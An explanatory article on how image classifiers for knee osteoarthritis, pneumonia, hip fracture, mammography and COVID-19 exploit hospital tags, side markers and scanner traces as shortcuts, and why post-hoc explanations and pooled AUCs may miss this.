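# Hospital tags on knee radiographs as a shortcut in osteoarthritis classification, and why post-hoc explanations may miss it

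## Knee radiographs, hospital tags and shortcuts

Knee osteoarthritis breaks down the cartilage of the knee and changes the shape of the bone around it. Doctors commonly judge its severity from a radiograph, an X-ray image of the joint, and researchers have trained neural networks to do the same. Many radiographs carry a tag with the name or initials of the hospital that took them. Some hospitals see far more osteoarthritis than others, so the tag alone predicts the diagnosis to some degree. A network can therefore score well by using the tag as a shortcut, but that score will hold only while the radiographs keep coming from the same hospitals.

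The main demonstration of this problem in knee radiographs is an experiment. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately added a hospital tag to radiographs and trained models that relied on it, to test whether common explanation methods would reveal that reliance. They did not find this shortcut in a product that any hospital was using.

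### What the radiograph shows

Cartilage barely shows up on an X-ray. In a front view of the knee, it appears as a dark gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone, and the gap shrinks as the cartilage thins. Radiologists call this joint-space narrowing. They also look for osteophytes, which are spurs of new bone at the edge of the joint, and for sclerosis, where the bone under the cartilage looks whiter because it has become denser.

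In 1957 Jonas Kellgren and John Lawrence combined these signs into a scale from 0 to 4. Kellgren had been studying rheumatism in coal miners and had found that observers disagreed widely about films of the hand, so the two of them set out to supply a common standard, with reference radiographs. Their scale is still the most widely used one for osteoarthritis on radiographs, according to Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, who give the grades in roughly this form:

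| KL grade | Original label | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No narrowing, no reaction in the bone |
| 1 | Doubtful | Doubtful narrowing, possible small osteophytes |
| 2 | Minimal | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis |
| 4 | Severe | Large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, deformed bone ends |

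Two steps on this scale matter more than the others. The step from grade 1 to grade 2 is the usual threshold for diagnosing osteoarthritis. The Brazilian classifier in *Development of a convolutional neural network for diagnosing osteoarthritis*, for example, counts grades 0 and 1 as negative and the rest as positive. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 can affect insurance coverage, because several US health insurers want a grade of 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement, as RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* reports. The grade also helps decide who may enter a clinical trial.

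Readers agree on the grades less than one would like. Kellgren and Lawrence reported a correlation of 0.83 between two observers for the knee, the best of the joints for which they compared observers. *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* (Alarcón Perico, Camacho Uribe and colleagues, 2024) lists seven later studies with figures from 0.33 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The seven used three different statistics, so the list is only a rough guide. Some of the variation comes from the choice of patients and X-ray view. Four observers reached 0.85 in *Reliability of three radiographic classification systems for knee osteoarthritis* (2021), but every patient went on to have a knee replacement, and advanced disease is probably easier to agree on. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 632 patients in which agreement was 0.38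 on the ordinary front view and 0.54 on a view with the knee bent.

In *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance for Radiographic Evaluation* (2024), eleven radiologists and orthopaedic doctors graded 225 knee studies from three European centres. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.77 without assistance and 0.85 with a commercial AI grader. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, since readers who all accept the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong. RSNA notes that when the tool suggested a wrong grade, its influence on readers accounted for about a third of the inaccurate gradings.

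Kellgren-Lawrence grades are hard to assign consistently, partly because Kellgren and Lawrence never specified which signs belonged to which grade. Kohn and colleagues report that a later review of research cohorts found five different descriptions of the same five grades. When two trained readers applied all five descriptions to the knees of 3,071 people, reproducibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 depending on the wording. Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, point out that grade 1 requires a "possible" osteophyte and grade 2 a "definite" one, with no objective boundary between the two. They also note that early osteophytes are small and faint, and that their appearance is sensitive to the angle and exposure of the film.

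A network learns from the readers' grades. If readers at one hospital tend to call a doubtful spur definite, that hospital's tag will predict a higher grade even if its patients are no different from those at other hospitals.

### What else is on the film

Radiographs show the hospital's name on purpose. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM–SPR Practice Parameter for Digital Radiography*, which is not legally binding, recommends that every image visibly show the patient's identity, the facility, the date and time, the side of the body and the person who performed the examination. The practice predates digital imaging. *A Film Identification System*, from a US Army training manual, describes technologists typing the patient's details and the institution's name on a card and exposing it onto a corner of the film before development.

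The side marker is separate from the hospital tag. It is the letter L or R, traditionally a piece of metal that the radiographer places in the beam and now often a digital stamp. Right and left knees are near mirror images, so a missing or wrong marker can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong leg. The standard in *Which side is which?*, from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, is a legible marker on every image. In *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022) examined 2,892 knee films from the University Hospital in Essen and found no marker on 1.3% of them and the wrong marker on 0.38%.

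Quinsten and colleagues wanted a network to tell left knees from right ones by their anatomy, but realized it could "cheat" by reading the letter that marks the side. They first thought of covering the letters with black rectangles, but this would have replaced one shortcut with another. Radiographers put the right marker on one side of the image and the left marker on the other, so the network could have used the rectangle's position instead. They therefore cropped the images until no marker was visible, then checked them a second time.

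Image processing and the edges of the X-ray beam also leave traces of the hospital in a radiograph. Every digital detector corrects its raw signal, and software then adjusts contrast, sharpness and noise before anyone sees the image. The American College of Radiology's document describes settings that depend on the manufacturer, the body part and the preferences of local radiologists. The edges of the beam leave a border, which some systems mask in black. A person comparing knee radiographs from two hospitals may not notice any of these differences, but they are all present in the pixel values.

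The best figures on the strength of these traces come from other parts of the body. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a network that identified which of four public collections a chest film came from with nearly perfect accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The example films from all four collections had text on them, so the result cannot separate the effect of the lettering from that of the scanner or the processing. Whole collections may well also differ more than two neighbouring hospitals do. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) sets up the same kind of test for identically prepared breast images from three collections, and treats it as well documented that an image's source can be recognised. It would be rash to assume that blanking out the text on a knee film hides where the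 film came from.

### Classifiers, shortcuts and how to score them

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values and outputs a score for each possible answer. Most classifiers for knee radiographs are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of small filters. The early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger patterns. During training, an algorithm runs thousands of graded films through the network, compares its answers with the readers' grades, and adjusts the filters slightly each time to reduce the error. Nothing in this process defines what a knee is or prevents the network from using the letters in the corner of the film.

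In *Automatic Detection of Knee Joints and Quantification of Knee Osteoarthritis Severity*, Antony, McGuinness and colleagues (2017) built an early automatic grader using films from two research collections. These included the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study that gathered films at several clinics. One network located the joint and cropped the film to it, and a second graded the crop. The grade matched the readers' for 61.9% of knees. The system recognised about 2% of grade 1 knees, which fits with how poorly people separate that grade from its neighbours. Li and Zhou's network reached 76.8% in 2026. Cropping to the joint also removes most of the lettering, though Quinsten and colleagues found side markers very close to the knee and sometimes on top of it. Cropping doesn't remove any traces the scanner leaves in the image of the joint itself.

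A *spurious signal* is an image feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the disease. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a hospital tag on a hand radiograph, which has no clinical bearing on the patient's age even if every young patient's radiograph happens to carry it. They add that judging a signal spurious requires knowledge of the field, not just statistics. A spurious signal becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it.

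The hospital tag carries real information, since a specialist clinic sees more bad knees than a general practice, and a doctor can reasonably consider where a patient comes from. But that information is about referrals in one place at one time, not about the knee in the picture, and a reader who relies on the grade takes it for a description of the joint.

Studies of this problem often report a model's *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Many studies also include an *external test*, which uses films from hospitals that supplied no training data, whereas an internal test uses films held back from the hospitals that supplied the training set. Quinsten and colleagues trained a network on films mostly from Siemens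 and Agfa machines, then tested it externally on about 490 films from a neighbouring hospital that used almost only Canon machines. It was at least as accurate there as on new films from their own hospital.

### Two hospitals and one tag

An invented example shows why the difference between the two kinds of test matters. Two hospitals, North and South, each send 500 knee films with the hospital's name printed in the corner. At North, 60% of the knees have osteoarthritis, and at South, 20% do. A model that uses only the name tag labels a film "osteoarthritis" when the tag reads North and "healthy" when it reads South.

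| | Osteoarthritis | Healthy | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 200 | Osteoarthritis | 300 |
| South | 100 | 400 | Healthy | 400 |
| Both | 400 | 600 | | 700 of 1,000 |

The model is right on 70% of the films, compared with 60% for answering "healthy" every time. Its AUC is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy knee in which it ranks the diseased knee higher, with ties counting half. The 400 diseased and 600 healthy knees make 240,000 pairs. In 300 × 400 = 120,000 of them, the diseased knee is from North and the healthy one from South, and the model ranks them correctly. In 100 × 200 = 20,000, the hospitals are reversed and the model ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 100,000, both knees are from the same hospital, so they tie. The AUC is therefore (120,000 + 50,000) / 240,000, or about 0.71.

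An internal test will not reveal the problem, because new films from North and South carry the same tags in the same proportions, and the model will again be right about 70% of the time. Then a third hospital, East, starts to use the model. All of East's films carry one tag that was not in the training data, so every film gets the same score and the AUC drops to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy could still be high. If the model happens to classify films with unknown tags as healthy and 80% of East's patients are healthy, it will be right on 80% of films without detecting any diseased knees.

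A real network would probably combine the appearance of the joint with the tag, rather than rely on the tag alone. The odds of osteoarthritis are 300 to 200 at North and 100 to 400 at South, a sixfold difference. If a joint's appearance is equally common in diseased and healthy knees, the best estimate of the probability of osteoarthritis is 60% with North's tag and 20% with South's, so a model with a 50% threshold would give two identical knees opposite diagnoses. If the appearance is instead fifty times as common in diseased knees as in healthy ones, the estimates are about 99% and 93%, and the tag hardly matters. The shortcut therefore matters most for borderline knees, around grades 1 and 2, where readers are least able to say that the model is wrong.

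Such a mixed model would also lose only part of its score at East. A partial drop on an external test can reveal a problem without showing its cause, because East may have older patients, other machines, or readers who grade more strictly.

### Asking a finished model for its reasons

To find the cause, many researchers use *post-hoc explanations*, which are accounts of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. They are routine in research on knees. In *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence*, Teoh, Othmani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 61 studies that paired a diagnostic model for knee osteoarthritis with a technique for explaining it, nearly nine in ten of the studies they had found. Researchers hope that doctors who can see what a prediction is based on will know when to trust it, although Teoh and colleagues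 concede that existing methods do not yet give assurance about individual decisions.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of method. Attribution maps score each pixel by how much it contributed to the output, and usually appear as a coloured overlay on the film. Concept tests measure how strongly a prediction depends on an idea the user chose in advance, such as "osteophyte" or "text in the corner". The third type ranks the training examples by how much each influenced a given prediction.

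Any of these methods might catch the model from North and South if the user already knows to look for the hospital tag. The map could highlight the tag, a concept test for lettering could come back positive, or the most influential training films could all turn out to be from one hospital. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether an engineer could discover the shortcut without being told about the tag. She receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis by the hospital tag and is about to go into use at a hospital.

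## Pneumonia and hip fracture: predicting from the hospital and the scanner

Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to their knee radiographs themselves. The suspicion that a network would exploit such a cue is older and came from unaltered hospital radiographs. Two early studies tested it, one on pneumonia and one on hip fracture.

Three claims are easily confused: that the hospital can be identified from a film, that a diagnostic model uses this information, and that the model has little else to rely on. Each needs its own experiment, because proving one can leave the others unresolved.

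### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital would work at another. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for radiographs. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three US hospital systems, which recorded pneumonia at very different rates.

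| Hospital system | Films | Mean age of patients | Films labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

Part of this gap comes from differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of people too ill to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana film came from an outpatient. The labels also contribute to the gap, because software marked a Mount Sinai film as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two systems used.

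The team took a standard network already trained on everyday photographs and trained three versions of it on films shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. One version used NIH films, one used Mount Sinai films, and one used both. The team tested each version on patients left out of its training, and kept all the Indiana films for an external test.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC at Indiana |
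|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two single-hospital models did worse at the other's hospital than at its own. The drop at Indiana was not significant, but with only 39 pneumonia films there, the test could have missed a fairly large one. Overall, internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of five comparisons. This is a much weaker result than "models fail at new hospitals", which is how people sometimes remember it.

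In the bottom row, the model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled films but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's films separately. Those two scores are within about 0.02 of what a model trained at that hospital alone achieved, so the extra training data barely helped at either one. The model did score higher at Indiana than either single-hospital model, but Indiana had so few pneumonia films that the confidence intervals overlap.

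After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that ignored the image and ranked every film by its hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled films was 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia films from the two hospitals but only 20% of the films without pneumonia. By the same arithmetic as in the two-hospital example, those shares give an AUC of about 0.86 for ranking by hospital alone.

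### How a network can tell the hospitals apart

The simple comparison model was given the hospital each film came from. A network given only pixels has to infer it, so the team trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the film. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. It was less accurate for Indiana, which had far fewer training films, identifying 737 of 771 correctly.

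To find which parts of a film revealed its hospital, the team divided each film into a 7-by-7 grid and computed how strongly the network's features in each square pointed to NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. No film had fewer than 21 such squares. The corners contributed most, and on individual films the strongest signal often came from the metal token used as the side marker. Each hospital had its own style of token.

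So many squares pointed to the right hospital that the team had to subtract each map's average to make the token stand out in the pictures. Anyone who saw only the adjusted pictures might conclude that covering the token would hide the hospital, but the unadjusted figures suggest that it would not. Those figures may overstate how much of the film identifies the hospital, however. Deep in a network, the features in one square draw on a wide area of film around it, so a token elsewhere could account for part of the certainty of the predictions from some of the 36 squares.

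The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose films were archived with black and white reversed and had distinctive lettering. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

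These results show that a network can identify the hospital, and even the department, from an image, but not that the pneumonia model did so, because separate networks were trained to identify hospitals and departments.

### Changing the imbalance on purpose

To test the second claim, the team built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The team trained a separate model on each cohort.

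| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced cohort, knowing the hospital doesn't help with prediction, and the internal and external scores are nearly equal. The internal score rises as the difference between the hospitals grows. In the most unbalanced cohorts, predicting from the hospital's name alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

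Moving the pneumonia cases to Mount Sinai raised the pooled AUC, and so did moving them to NIH. If the models had simply given Mount Sinai films higher scores because those patients look sicker, moving the cases to NIH would have lowered it. The models must therefore have picked up whichever association between hospital and pneumonia their training films contained. This is strong evidence that a pneumonia model uses the hospital when the hospital is informative.

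The figures in the external column fall as the imbalance grows, as one would expect if the models relied on a clue that is useless in Indiana. But these figures are less certain, because each rests on the same 39 pneumonia films, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model not to use whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The front-to-back view is typical of portable machines, so it is associated with sicker patients. Their model did better than an ordinary one on films from an outside hospital, which suggests that the ordinary model had relied on the view.

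Training models to suppress information about the hospital has had less consistent results. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training method that made the source of a film harder to recover from a network's internal features but improved pneumonia detection at new sites only in some cases. A model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it much, in which case removing that information helps little.

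External scores also vary more than one would expect from shortcuts alone. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* gives results for seven network designs on four public collections. One design, trained on films from a Boston hospital, had an average AUC of 0.879 on that collection and between 0.47 and 0.51 on the other three, about the same as guessing. Another, trained on films from Stanford, scored 0.816 on that collection and 0.880 on a Spanish one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the individual figures are weak evidence. Still, a good external score doesn't prove that a model avoids shortcuts.

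### Hip fracture and the trail of the scanner

A year after the pneumonia study, several of the same researchers looked for shortcuts inside a single health system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 23,557 hip films from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. Software that read the radiologists' notes labeled about 3% of the films as showing a fracture.

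They asked what else a network could predict from a hip radiograph besides fracture. Of the nineteen other variables available, five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other fourteen described how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician, the date and the urgency of the order. The team reduced each variable to two values and trained a model to predict it from the image.

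All twenty predictions from the films, including fracture, were better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture and about the same, 0.79, for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. It was 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer and 1.00 for the scanner model. The 1.00 is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the test included only the two most common scanners.

In the hip study, the image predicted the scanner perfectly, but the scanner's association with fracture was far from perfect. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites the study as a case of the scanner's identity predicting fracture with perfect accuracy.

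Most of the other variables were also associated with fracture, fifteen of the nineteen significantly so across the whole dataset. Without the image, the hospital variables already known when the film was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to them did not help. The model therefore had many potential shortcuts, and Badgeley and colleagues used matching to find out whether it had relied on them.

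### Why matching isolates the bone

Matching changes only the test films, not the model. An AUC measures how often the model ranks a film with a fracture above one without. In the ordinary test set, the two films in such a pair differ in many ways. The patient with the fracture is probably older, is more likely to have fallen, and may well have been sent to a different machine. A model can rank the pair correctly using any of these differences, and the pair counts fully toward the AUC whichever one it uses.

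The team kept all 207 test films with fractures, matched each to the fracture-free film with the most similar recorded details, and discarded the remaining fracture-free films. They measured similarity with Gower's distance, which combines differences in numbers, such as age, with differences in categories, such as scanner.

After matching, each scanner accounts for about the same share of films with fractures as of films without. A model that uses only the scanner therefore gives both groups the same spread of scores, and its AUC drops to 0.5. (Matching on hospital would likewise lower the name-tag model's AUC in the two-hospital example from 0.71 to 0.5.) A model that relies on the break in the bone should lose little, because one film in each pair still shows a break and the other doesn't. The drop in AUC therefore indicates how much of the original AUC depended on the matched variables.

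| Films without fracture in the test | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| A random selection, one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The random selection is a control, which shows that shrinking the test set and raising the share of fractures from 3% to half does not by itself change the AUC. With everything matched, the model had an AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so it was using little besides the clues from the patient and the hospital to predict fractures.

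Matching only on age and sex, as many studies do, would have made the model appear sound. The drop to 0.67 is hard to interpret because matching on pain and falls also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, so part of the drop may be due to the scanners.

Matching balances only recorded variables, so a model that keeps its AUC after matching could still be using an unrecorded one. A large drop in AUC is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation because matching selects harder comparisons. A patient who fell, is in pain and has an urgent order may have other damage on the film, and even a model that uses no shortcuts could be less accurate on such patients than on the average outpatient.

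The model's design also matters, because it may have removed fine detail of the bone before the final prediction step. The team shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers, from which a simple formula predicted fracture. They did this because they needed many comparable models quickly. But scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, and only 572 training films showed a fracture.

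A second hip model performed equally well when tested the same way. William Gale and colleagues had built it for emergency patients in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and fully matched films. The Adelaide data had fewer variables available for matching, so the test was easier to pass. The model also had about twice as many training films, a fracture rate of 12%, and partly hand-checked labels. It first cropped each film to the hip joint and kept the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences, though they suspected that cropping helped. Models do not inevitably rely on the scanner, even when it is easy to identify from the film.

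A recent fall does make a fracture more likely, but Badgeley and colleagues argue that the radiologist already knows about the fall. If the model's score partly reflects the fall and the radiologist treats that score as new evidence from the bone, the radiologist counts the fall twice. The researchers simulated such a reader by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, a small but statistically significant drop from the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the details together.

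### When two datasets score higher together than apart

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) later found a result in breast imaging similar to the pneumonia study's 0.931 and worked out its cause in detail. They trained a cancer detector on mammograms from a US hospital and a UK collection. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams in the test set and in 31.4% of the UK collection, which was deliberately rich in cancers. The model's AUC was 0.838 on the US exams, 0.892 on the UK exams, and 0.945 on the two together.

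The pooled AUC can fall outside the range of the two separate AUCs because pooling adds comparisons that neither dataset contains, between a cancer from one country and a healthy exam from the other. The test set had 102 US and 590 UK cancers, and 11,491 US and 1,290 UK healthy exams. Multiplying the cancer and healthy counts gives the number of pairs of each kind, and therefore each kind's share of the total. The paper reports that the AUCs for the two kinds of cross-country pair differ by 0.367. Together with the pooled AUC, this difference determines both values, which the table gives approximately.

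| Cancer from | Healthy exam from | Share of all pairs | AUC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 77% | about 0.98 |
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 |
| US | UK | 1% | about 0.61 |

The model tended to give UK exams higher scores, whether or not they showed cancer. This tendency favours the right answer in 77% of the pairs and the wrong one in 1%, so the average makes the model look better than it is.

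The general rule is short. Suppose that a model has the same AUC, *A*, within each of two hospitals, and that it gives higher scores at the hospital with more disease. Let *p* be the share of all diseased cases that come from that hospital and *q* the share of all healthy cases that do. Write *A*₊ for the AUC on the cross-hospital pairs that its habit helps and *A*₋ for the AUC on those that it hurts. Then:

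pooled AUC − *A* = *p*(1 − *q*)(*A*₊ − *A*) − *q*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *A*₋)

Suppose two hospitals of equal size have disease rates of 20% and 80%, and a mediocre model has *A* = 0.7. Then *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so the helpful pairs have a weight of 0.64 and the harmful ones 0.04. If the model scores every film from the second hospital above every film from the first, *A*₊ is 1, *A*₋ is 0, and the pooled AUC is 0.86. A simulation by Tsue and colleagues with the same disease rates gave 0.85. If the two disease rates are equal, *p* equals *q* and the weights are the same. With bell-shaped scores like those in the simulation, the harmful pairs then lower the pooled AUC at least as much as the helpful pairs raise it, so pooling cannot inflate the result.

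An inflated pooled AUC does not prove that a model learned a shortcut in training. The pneumonia model trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the pooled films (0.862) than at either hospital (0.717 and 0.802), although its training data gave it no way to learn the difference between hospitals. This could have happened just because patients at Mount Sinai looked sicker. The absence of inflation does not rule out a shortcut either. Tsue and colleagues found no inflation across two types of scanner, although their model tended to give higher scores to exams from the newer type.

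Retraining gave better evidence of a shortcut. The team drew cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries, so the country no longer helped predict cancer. The AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.861 on US exams and from 0.892 to 0.918 on UK exams, while the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. A developer who chose between the two models by pooled AUC would have picked the one that did worse in both countries. The gap between helpful and harmful pairs also shrank, from 0.367 to 0.092.

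The team had already removed all markings outside the breast, so lettering was not the cause in this case. They did this because a model trained on images with the breast blanked out and only the printed view markers left reached an AUC of 0.691 on the US exams. In that dataset, cancer was about twice as common on images without a marker, so a missing marker helped predict cancer. Even with the markers gone, a separate network could tell US images from UK ones with an AUC of 0.954.

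The standard statistical remedy is to compute the AUC within each hospital and then average the results. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, describe a version that weights each centre by its share of the diseased cases. Applied to the figures above, this method lowers the pneumonia model's AUC from 0.931 to about 0.80 and the first mammography model's from 0.945 to about 0.88. The balanced mammography model gets about 0.91, so it now correctly ranks above the first. Meisner and colleagues add that an average can hide a centre where the model does badly, so the AUC for each centre is worth reporting as well. This also applies to a knee model tested at several clinics.

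*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* describes the most extreme imbalance. The researchers added films from two outside collections to those from a Canadian screening programme, but used only abnormal cases from the outside collections, so every outside film in the training set was positive. On Canadian test films, the AUC fell from 0.737 to about 0.64 with either collection added and to 0.620 with both. The same image features predicted a film's source with an AUC of 0.9998, even with everything outside the breast blanked.

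The paper's explanation is that the model drifted towards recognising the source, but one of its own results fits this badly. On a test set that included outside positives, a model that relied on the source should have identified those films almost perfectly, and the AUC should have risen sharply, as it did for the US and UK exams. It stayed at about 0.65. The films certainly contained information about their source, and adding the outside films did damage, but this experiment does not show that the model used the source.

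## COVID-19: a case in which heat maps exposed the markers

In the Canadian mammography experiment, the outside collections supplied only positive films, but the home programme supplied both positive and negative ones. Many early developers of COVID-19 detectors, by contrast, took all their positive films from one set of sources and all their negative films from another, because few hospitals had released chest films of infected patients in 2020. They often reported accuracies well above 90%.

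DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind and examined what they relied on. Attribution maps helped by highlighting side markers and other marks on the films, and the team then showed that swapping a marker changed the output. These markers were already on the films, whereas Adebayo and colleagues added their knee tag themselves. The COVID-19 detectors were also mostly research models. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged clinical use "rare or nonexistent", though at least one published model had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

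### Where the films came from

The team assembled two datasets. Dataset I copied the usual recipe, and Dataset II was meant to be a fairer one.

| | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in papers and from websites | 112,120, from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

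DeGrave and colleagues describe the usual practice of taking COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative radiographs from separate sources as near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources coincides perfectly with the diagnosis. In the North and South example, this would mean that every arthritic knee came from North and every healthy one from South. A model that used only the name tag would then have an AUC of 1 on an internal test.

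The usual remedies also fail. Matching requires a healthy film from the same source as each diseased one, and there are none. Training a network to suppress the source would also remove the information it needs for diagnosis, because the source and the diagnosis are now the same label.

Dataset II looks better in that all its films came from one region and one research team published both collections, but the negative films came from a single hospital and the positive films from several, and the two collections covered different years.

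### The drop on outside films

The detector was DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network that several of the published studies had also used. When the team trained it on Dataset I, it did very well on new films from Dataset I but lost half of its performance on Dataset II. "Half" presumably refers to the AUC's margin above 0.5, since halving an AUC near 1 would make the detector no better than guessing. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would halve that margin.

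Models trained on Dataset II also did well on films from that dataset and badly on films from the other, although the team had expected them to hold up better. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, found the same pattern when they trained networks to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Training on the two Valencian collections gave an AUC of 0.96 on new films from those collections and 0.63 on films from others. Training on positive films from Germany and negative films from the NIH gave an AUC that fell from 1.00 to 0.38. That is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so what the model had learned from the German and NIH films misled it on films from elsewhere.

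The drop in performance could have had other causes. The network might have been too complex, but two simpler models did no better on outside films. The drop might also have come from a difference in what "positive" meant. Authors tend to publish films on which the disease is visible, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal film. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencian films, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

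In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained three published designs on COVIDx, a popular compilation of public films, to distinguish between COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Their accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx and 22% to 45% on outside films. But only 6% of the pneumonia films from COVIDx's main source had originally been labelled as pneumonia, and the compilers had excluded films with other lung diseases from the "normal" class. The outside films were therefore harder to classify as well as being from a new source, and the added difficulty probably explains some of the drop.

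### Attribution maps and altered films

To find the features behind the drop, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which scores each pixel by comparing the film with many others, in this case COVID-negative films from the training data. The method blends a comparison film into the film under study in small steps and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel along the way. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the two films at the pixel, then averages over many comparison films. In symbols, the score of pixel *i* in film *x* is

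φᵢ(*x*) = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

where *f* is the model's output, *x*′ is a randomly chosen comparison film, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the blend has gone.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. Many also highlighted the side markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. They also highlighted arrows and annotations that appeared only in the positive films of Dataset I. The strongest highlights on one positive film were in the bottom corners, and the map for another highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image to assess COVID-19. The team thought these highlights reflected how patients had stood and the direction of the X-ray beam.

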